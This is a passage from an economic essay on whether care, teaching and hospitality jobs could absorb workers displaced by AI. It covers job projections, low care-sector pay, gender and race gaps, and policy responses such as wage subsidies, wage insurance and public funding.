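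In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) says the book's test is whether the rest of a job still works when someone takes one task away. A truck driver's job is close to a single task, because other people load the truck and plan the route. Garicano thinks regulation is the main protection for jobs like this. The job of a bank manager who looks after small businesses is harder to split up, because researching a client's finances prepares the manager to meet the client.

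Suppose these managers spend 60% of their time on research and 40% in meetings. If AI did the research and the meetings went just as well, each manager could see two and a half times as many clients, and the bank would need only 40% as many managers to serve the same clients. If managers had to do the research themselves to run a good meeting, the bank would still need all of them.

This would be true even if clients didn't care whether they met a person. But where clients do care, their preference also keeps a person doing the tasks that can't be separated from the meeting, such as research.

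When a job's tasks can't be split between a person and a machine, that protects the job only until a machine can do all of them. Even then, a client who places extra value on a human doing the work would still have a reason to choose the person.

Companies can also redesign jobs before machines get that far. Owens describes research by Garicano and Paul Heaton on American police departments that adopted crime-mapping computers. Departments that only installed the computers saw no improvement in crime rates or in the number of crimes they solved. Departments saw gains when they also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results. If AI is similar, employment might look stable for years and then change quickly once companies reorganize. Workers who had done the automated task would then compete for the remaining tasks, which could lower their pay.

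Exposure scores mostly ignore these connections between tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026 and warns that all five of their sources treat the parts of a job as independent. A high exposure score may therefore overstate the risk more for a radiologist than for someone who does one task all day.

### Could these sectors take in 10 million people?

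The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers to visibly raise total unemployment. But if 10 million people lost jobs outside the relational sectors, and all of them kept looking for work without finding any, the rate would rise to about 10%. That is the bottom of the 10–20% range that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could cause within five years.

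The sectors would have to grow by 20% from Imas's figure of 50 million jobs to hire all 10 million workers, or by 17% from the broader count of 57.5 million. Whether they could would depend largely on how fast the other jobs disappeared.

| Time over which 10 million people lose their jobs | New jobs needed each year | Compared with growth in the year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 million | 6.3 times as many |
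| 5 years | 2 million | 3.8 times as many |
| 10 years | 1 million | 1.9 times as many |
| 20 years | 500,000 | About the same |

Even 20 years may be optimistic. People entering the workforce take some of the jobs these sectors usually add, which leaves fewer for displaced workers. The sectors would probably also lose some jobs to AI. If they lost a tenth of their 57.5 million jobs, they would have to create almost 16 million for a net gain of 10 million.

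Health care and social assistance would also have to expand by 42% to take in 10 million people on their own, and the other sectors have hardly grown. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects private employers in health care and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. That is an increase of 9.5%, slightly more than the 8.4% it expected for 2024 to 2034 in *Employment Projections* (2025). It expects the whole economy to add only 5.9 million jobs by 2035.

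Care providers could hire more people than these projections show if AI left millions looking for work and somebody paid for the extra care. The bureau assumes that almost everyone who wants a job will have one, so total employment in its projections can't grow much faster than the labour force. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that lower immigration has contributed to slower job growth. The bureau also says its methods are unlikely to work well if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

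Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy* points out that the American economy absorbed a large increase in the number of women and African Americans with jobs during the late 20th century, as health care, education, hospitality and other services expanded. But that took decades, and it shows only that services can grow a great deal when people can pay for them.

### What would stop people from moving?

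The bureau expects office and administrative work to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035. Axios reports that the bureau also expects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides, which in principle is enough for everyone who loses an office job.

Training wouldn't be the main obstacle to becoming an aide, because most people can learn the job within weeks. Other care jobs take much longer to enter. A registered nurse needs at least two years of study and has to pass a licensing exam. The bureau expects the number of nurse practitioners to grow by 41%, but they also need a graduate degree. Someone who retrains at 50 has far fewer years to earn back the cost than someone who does so at 22.

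It may therefore help that most of the gap in the payroll study is among young workers. Students who see fewer openings in programming can switch to nursing before they graduate, but recent computing graduates have already paid to train for programming.

AI could also change how much training a job needs. Imas describes an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. When accounting software removed the simpler parts of bookkeeping, the remaining work became more specialized, so pay rose and fewer people qualified. When inventory systems removed the harder parts of warehouse work, more people could do it, so employment grew and pay fell. An AI that helped aides recognize signs of illness might let them do some of a nurse's work, but only if licensing laws allowed it.

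Location may be less of a problem than it was for factory workers, because almost every town has a school, a restaurant and older people who need care. But a town that loses a large office employer also loses customers and tax revenue. Its restaurants and schools might then have to cut staff just as more people apply to work there.

Many people would also have to accept a large pay cut. Average pay is $55.70 an hour in information and $23.90 in leisure and hospitality. Hospitality already has plenty of applicants. About 847,000 people who last worked in the sector were unemployed in October 2026, a rate of 6.2%, compared with 3.0% in education and health services.

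Some displaced workers may not want to do care work, which can involve lifting people, washing them and working at night. Women hold 77% of the jobs in private education and health services, so many men would have to enter occupations where they would be in a small minority. This imbalance doesn't prove that men would refuse the work, because some may lack the qualifications or may never have considered it.

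Workers' reluctance to do a job matters more in relational work than in most other work. A warehouse worker who would rather be elsewhere can still get parcels out on time. But if care home residents value staff who care about them, someone who took the job only because an insurance company stopped hiring may not provide that. If so, care homes could fill every vacancy and still be short of the kind of carer people would pay more for.

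### Where have people gone so far?

Brookings, an American think tank, cites a McKinsey estimate that 8.6 million American workers changed occupation between 2019 and 2022, or about 2.9 million a year. If 10 million more had to move over ten years, this rate would rise by about a third. But the estimate covers the pandemic, when work was unusually disrupted. It also includes people who left voluntarily for something better, some of whom will have moved out of relational work, for example from a restaurant to an office.

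The payroll study suggests that growth in other work has partly made up for the loss of exposed jobs among young workers. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for 57% of employment among people aged 22 to 25. The fall in those jobs reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%, but growth in less exposed jobs made up for roughly two thirds of that, so the total fell by 1.9%. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

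The study compares numbers of jobs, so it can't show whether the people who missed out on exposed jobs found other work. Less exposed work also includes far more than relational work. A graduate who couldn't find a programming job might have taken a job in a nursery, on a building site or in a warehouse, and only the nursery job would support the idea that relational work absorbs people whom AI displaces.

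## Who gets the relational jobs, what do they pay, and who can afford the service?

Among relational jobs, nursing pays nearly twice the American median wage, while childcare pays about 30% less than the median. The preference for a human worker explains little of this gap. Women do most care work. Many people who need care can't pay much for it, so pay and access depend heavily on public budgets.

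### What the jobs pay

Most of the figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and are for May 2025. The childcare figure comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 39-9011.00*.

| | Median hourly pay | Compared with all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers | $16.82 | −31% |
| Waiters | $16.94 | −31% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $17.21 | −30% |
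| Preschool teachers | $18.34 | −25% |
| Tutors | $20.84 | −15% |
| All jobs | $24.51 | |
| Clergy | $29.24 | +19% |
| Marriage and family therapists | $32.18 | +31% |
| Registered nurses | $46.90 | +91% |

Elementary school teachers earn an average of $72,650 a year, 4% more than the average for all jobs.

Clergy, childcare workers and family therapists topped Friis and Riley's list of jobs that people don't want automated, yet family therapists earn almost twice as much as childcare workers. Only a tenth of childcare workers make $22.12 an hour or more, and that wage is below the median for all jobs.

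These figures leave out self-employed people and those who work for private households, including many nannies and piano teachers. Hourly pay also doesn't reflect how few hours some carers work. A home care aide working full-time at the median wage would earn about $35,800 a year. PHI (2025), an American organization that studies care jobs, estimates that direct care workers have median annual earnings of just under $26,000, which is partly because so many work part-time. It also finds that 36% of direct care workers live in low-income households.

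Nurses earn more than aides partly because they train for years, so the table can't show whether care work itself pays badly. Researchers therefore compare carers with similar workers in other jobs. Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre found in 2002 that the carers earned less. Folbre's article for Equitable Growth, *Care work as a team sport*, says newer work by Budig, Melissa Hodges and England confirms this. The Economic Policy Institute's *Care workers are deeply undervalued and underpaid* reports that the newer work estimates the pay penalty at 15% for women and 6% for men.

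Folbre (2020) found that essential workers in care earned 19% less than other essential workers, after adjusting for gender, education, race and other characteristics. Among professionals, the gap was 23%. Folbre also cites studies that follow the same people over time and still find a penalty. The lower pay therefore can't be due only to care attracting people who would earn less in any job, although some carers may accept lower pay because they like the work.

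### Why is the pay so low?

The extra amount a buyer would pay for a human limits what a worker can charge, but competition between workers usually keeps the price lower. Parents might be willing to pay a lot to have a person raise their baby instead of a robot, but they don't have to if several suitable carers will do the job for $17 an hour.

*Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both keep people from being killed, but far more people can do the crossing guard's job.

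Carers also find it hard to show how much difference they make. Folbre compares care to American football, where one defender's contribution is harder to measure than a baseball player's. If a patient recovers, the credit may belong to several nurses, a doctor and the patient's family. Some of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, such as the future employers of a well-taught child. By contrast, someone who brings a bank a profitable client can more easily ask for a share of the profit.

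A family may value a carer highly and still be unable to afford one. Forty hours of home care a week at carers' median wage costs 70% of what a full-time worker on the American median wage earns, before tax and any agency fee. A nursery can spread the cost by having each carer look after several children, but then each child gets less attention.

As a result, governments pay for much of this work, and the rates they pay limit wages. If a public program pays an agency a fixed hourly fee for care, the agency can't raise wages much without losing money, even if clients are very fond of their aides. In an interview with the Stone Center (2023), a research centre at the City University of New York, Folbre says that bureaucratic rules, precedent and tight budgets determine much of public-sector pay. Average pay for elementary school teachers, for example, ranges from $52,300 in Mississippi to $97,970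 in Washington state. Living costs explain part of that gap, but parents in Washington probably don't value teachers almost twice as much as parents in Mississippi do.

### Would new workers push wages down?

If AI displaces office workers, some will look for work in care, teaching and hospitality. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay rises when machines take over a job's simpler tasks and falls when they take over its harder ones. The theory helps predict which jobs these workers could enter and what would happen to pay.

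Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) measures these effects. Between 1980 and 2018, the average pay of accounting clerks, whose simpler tasks went to computers, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 while their number rose from 540,000 to 1.48 million. The same pattern appeared across 303 occupations. When a job's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%.

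Software that explains fractions and marks homework takes over the tasks that teachers train to do. On this theory, schools that replace teachers with guides could eventually pay the guides less than they paid the teachers.

Autor and Thompson (2026) make a similar prediction for medicine in *Beyond Job Displacement*. If AI diagnoses patients, doctors' pay may fall. Nurse practitioners could earn more by taking on some of the doctors' work, if the law allows it, and towns that struggle to attract specialists would get better care.

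Home care involves less expertise that automation could replace, and displaced workers could enter it quickly. Where public fees or a minimum wage already keep pay near a floor, more applicants might mostly help agencies fill vacancies. Elsewhere, they would probably push wages down. Licensing requirements protect nurses and therapists from this competition for longer.

Autor and Thompson may underestimate the skill in human contact, because they measure a task's expertise by how rare and specialized the words in its description are. Comforting a dying patient takes only common words to describe, but not everyone can do it well. If machines took over a nurse's paperwork and comforting patients became a larger part of the job, the job could require more expertise.

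Employers might still not pay for the extra skill. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2025) compared American occupations by how much they require social skills, such as persuasion and noticing how others feel. In business services, occupations requiring one standard deviation more social skill paid 5.8% more. In care, the difference was only 2.3% and could be due to chance. Liepmann and Hegewisch suggest that carers receive little of the value they create because so much of it goes to the public. If so, carers' pay could stay low even as machines make social skills a larger part of the job.

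### Who does the work?

Between 2015 and 2024, women made up 75.3% of American care workers and 46.8% of workers in business services, a sector with similar educational requirements. Care employed 41% of all working women. Occupations with a higher share of women paid less, even after Liepmann and Hegewisch adjusted for education, age and working time. An occupation that was 80% female paid about 6% less than one that was 50% female, and the difference was almost as large for men as for women.

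This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that wages fall because women enter a job. But it is a reason to doubt that growth in care would narrow the gap between men's and women's pay, because the new jobs would be in work that many women already do, at wages below what similar workers earn elsewhere. More men might enter care if they had fewer alternatives, but men's and women's occupations have converged slowly so far. Almost half of American women would have had to change occupation in 2024 to match men's distribution across jobs, down from about two thirds in 1972.

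IWPR, an American institute that studies women's work, reports that one in five Black women worked in health care occupations in 2024, as nurses as well as aides. Across all occupations, Black women working full-time, year-round earned 65 cents for every dollar earned by non-Hispanic White men. Friis and Riley found that the jobs people most resist automating disproportionately employ White people and pay more on average, so this resistance may protect low-paid Black carers less than better-paid professionals.

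### Stars and everyone else

A few high earners raise average pay much more in music and acting than in nursing. Nurses' average pay is 4% above their median. Musicians and singers average $60.46 an hour, 26% above their median, and actors average $58.29, twice their median of $29.05.

These figures probably understate the inequality among performers. They leave out self-employed people, who include many bar musicians and some of the biggest stars, and they don't measure how often people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no annual wage for actors or musicians because many of them don't work full-time all year. A musician who earns a nurse's hourly rate for two evenings a week makes much less in a year than a full-time nurse.

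A film lets one actor perform for millions of people without extra work, so audiences can all choose the same few favourites. An aide can wash only one patient at a time, which keeps aides from becoming rich but also stops the best aide from taking everyone else's clients. Live performance falls in between, because a star can fill a stadium but can't play at every venue on the same night.

### Do these jobs depend on rich customers?

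High earners buy many of the services that low-paid workers provide. In *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, Mazzolari and Ragusa studied services that replace work people could do at home, such as cooking, cleaning, repairs and childcare. In 2004, American households headed by someone who hadn't finished high school spent 4.5% of their budget on these services, while those headed by someone with a doctorate spent 11%. In 2005, these services employed a quarter of the lowest-paid tenth of workers and less than 2% of the highest-paid tenth.

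Mazzolari and Ragusa then compared 242 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005. In cities where the best-paid tenth's share of wages grew by 4 percentage points more, hours worked in these services grew by 8% more, or 16% more after further adjustments for differences between cities. Falling wages at the bottom could produce the same pattern, so they predicted each city's growth in top wages from its mix of well-paid jobs in 1980 and pay trends elsewhere. They estimate that high earners' spending may explain a third of the growth in low-skill service jobs for people without a college education in the 1990s.

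They are less sure about pay. The wage penalty for working in these services shrank after 1980, which fits rising demand, but they consider their evidence on wages within cities only suggestive.

*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, a later paper, suggests that general income growth matters more than having a few rich customers, though it measures a somewhat different effect.

Neither study shows that customers want a person to do the work. Mazzolari and Ragusa think high earners pay others to cook and clean because their own time is valuable. A robot that cleaned as well as a person would save them as much time, so many of these jobs could disappear even if customers' tastes stayed the same.

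Customers' incomes may also be at risk. The well-paid people in the city study earned wages, often in professional jobs where AI can now do some of the work. If lawyers and programmers earn less, they may go back to cooking for themselves. The owners of AI companies could spend more instead, but cleaners and childminders have to live near their clients, so a rich household in San Francisco can't employ a childminder in Cleveland.

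### Human attention for the rich, machines for everyone else?

The sociologist Allison Pugh uses the term "connective labour" for work that depends on an emotional understanding between the worker and another person. Pugh's essay *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, draws on interviews with more than 100 people and hundreds of hours of watching them work. Interviewees told Pugh that the work succeeds when the client, student or patient feels "seen". One nurse practitioner remembered treating the injured feet of a man at a homeless shelter. The treatment couldn't solve his larger problems, but the nurse thought few people ever looked him in the eye.

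Pugh warns that rich people will hire trainers, chefs and advisers while poor people increasingly deal with machines. The underpaid workers who serve the rich might have to put their own children in front of a screen. Pugh's main example is online preschool, which nearly half of Utah's four-year-olds used.

Financial advice and therapy already fit this pattern to some extent, because many people can't afford a human adviser or find a therapist.

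But income doesn't always determine who gets a human and who gets a machine. Online preschool enrolls nearly half of one state's four-year-olds, who can't all be poor, and some rich parents choose machine teaching by sending their children to Alpha. Public schools give poor children human teachers, and public insurance pays for human carers for many older people who couldn't afford them. If governments keep paying for human teachers and carers, access to them need not depend so much on income.

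The effect of AI on poorer people also depends on whether it replaces a human. A student who could never afford a tutor gains from an AI that teaches nearly as well. When a school replaces a teacher with the same AI, a poor student may learn as much but lose someone who notices them. Counting how many poor people use AI would not distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by measuring how many minutes of a teacher's, nurse's or carer's time people at different incomes receive as AI spreads.

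Pugh's interviews can't show how much clients value being seen, because people who do the work may overrate its value to clients. Pugh also accepts that human attention carries a risk of judgement, and cites engineers who say people are more honest with computers about their struggles.

Pugh thinks AI might raise the value of human contact even where it has paid badly. American radiologists earn a median of $202 an hour and family doctors $117, although family doctors usually spend more time with patients. One radiologist told Pugh that the profession needed to start explaining scans to patients in person to protect itself from AI. If machines read scans well enough, family doctors could gain bargaining power relative to radiologists. Low-paid carers couldn't count on the same gain, because many more people can do their work.

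### Countries that can't pay for the shift

Imas expects rising incomes to fund the move to relational work in rich countries. A country that makes standard goods for export could lose the income it would need to make the same move.

Suppose a country earns 100 from exports, and its people spend half their income on imports and half on one another's services. Their total income is 200, of which 100 comes from services. If foreign robots take half the export business, total income falls to 100 and spending on services falls to 50. People want the services as much as before but have less money to pay for them.

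Cheaper imports would reduce the loss. If import prices also halved, the remaining 50 of export income would buy as much from abroad as before, and people could go on teaching and caring for one another at lower prices. But export income could fall faster than the price of imported food, fuel and medicine.

The effects would vary by country. A country that exports copper might gain if AI increases demand for it, while one that sells clothing or customer service is at greater risk because its customers mostly care about the result rather than who produces it.

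Poorer countries could instead sell human services to richer ones, through tourism or by sending carers abroad. Mazzolari and Ragusa found that immigrants already hold an above-average share of jobs in services such as cleaning and childcare. But rich countries can close their borders to these workers, and nurses who emigrate can't look after patients in their own countries.

### Subsidies, public services and cash

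Ozimek's essay for EIG recommends a wage subsidy, in which the government adds to what workers earn. This raises low pay and makes employers more willing to hire. The subsidy can't create jobs where nobody wants human work, so Ozimek thinks demand for a human touch would make it effective.

The learner in the earlier example would pay $15 extra for a human teacher, but a human lesson costs $40 and a machine lesson $5. A $25 subsidy would cut the teacher's price to $15, and the learner would choose the teacher again. But the human lesson would still cost $35 more to provide, and the learner values the human contact at $15. The subsidy makes sense if keeping the teacher in work is worth at least the remaining $20 to society. Ozimek believes that work matters for people's well-being, but gives no estimate of what the policy would cost.

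Autor and Thompson suggest wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs. An American program for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time, such as two years. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The program paid for itself because workers paid more in taxes and collected less in unemployment benefits. But it didn't help people return to better-paid work any faster, so an office worker who permanently becomes an aide would still take the full pay cut when the payments ended.

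Public funding of care and teaching would deal more directly with low fees and clients who can't pay. Bocconi University's *Poorly Paid Care Workers* describes a comparison of 25 countries in which the pay penalty for care work was much larger in the United States than in Finland or Denmark. These countries differ in many ways, so public spending may not be the reason, but the comparison shows that care work doesn't have to pay as badly as it does in the United States.

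Raising the pay of America's 4.3 million home care aides by $7.30 an hour, the gap between their median wage and that of all workers, would cost about $65 billion a year if they all worked full-time. Many work part-time, so the actual cost would be lower. The government would also have to require human carers, since agencies could otherwise spend the extra money on machines.

With cash, someone who wants a human carer could hire one, and someone who prefers a robot could spend the money on something else. Cash would raise carers' pay only if enough people spent it on care, or if it let some carers turn down bad jobs. Ozimek thinks that growth from AI would make redistribution affordable and that the obstacle is political. One reader replied that Americans fiercely oppose even the modest redistribution they have now.

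Autor and Thompson share some of that worry. They prefer to give everyone a stake in companies and other productive assets from birth, because people who receive dividends depend less on voters' continued generosity. This would take decades to spread wealth widely and would need rules to stop people from quickly selling their stakes to the rich. It would also do little for a parent who needs childcare next month, whereas public funding could start much sooner.

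Autor and Thompson acknowledge that policies like these in rich countries would do nothing for most of the world's workers. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to an American robot would have no claim on the owner's profits or on the taxes the owner pays.
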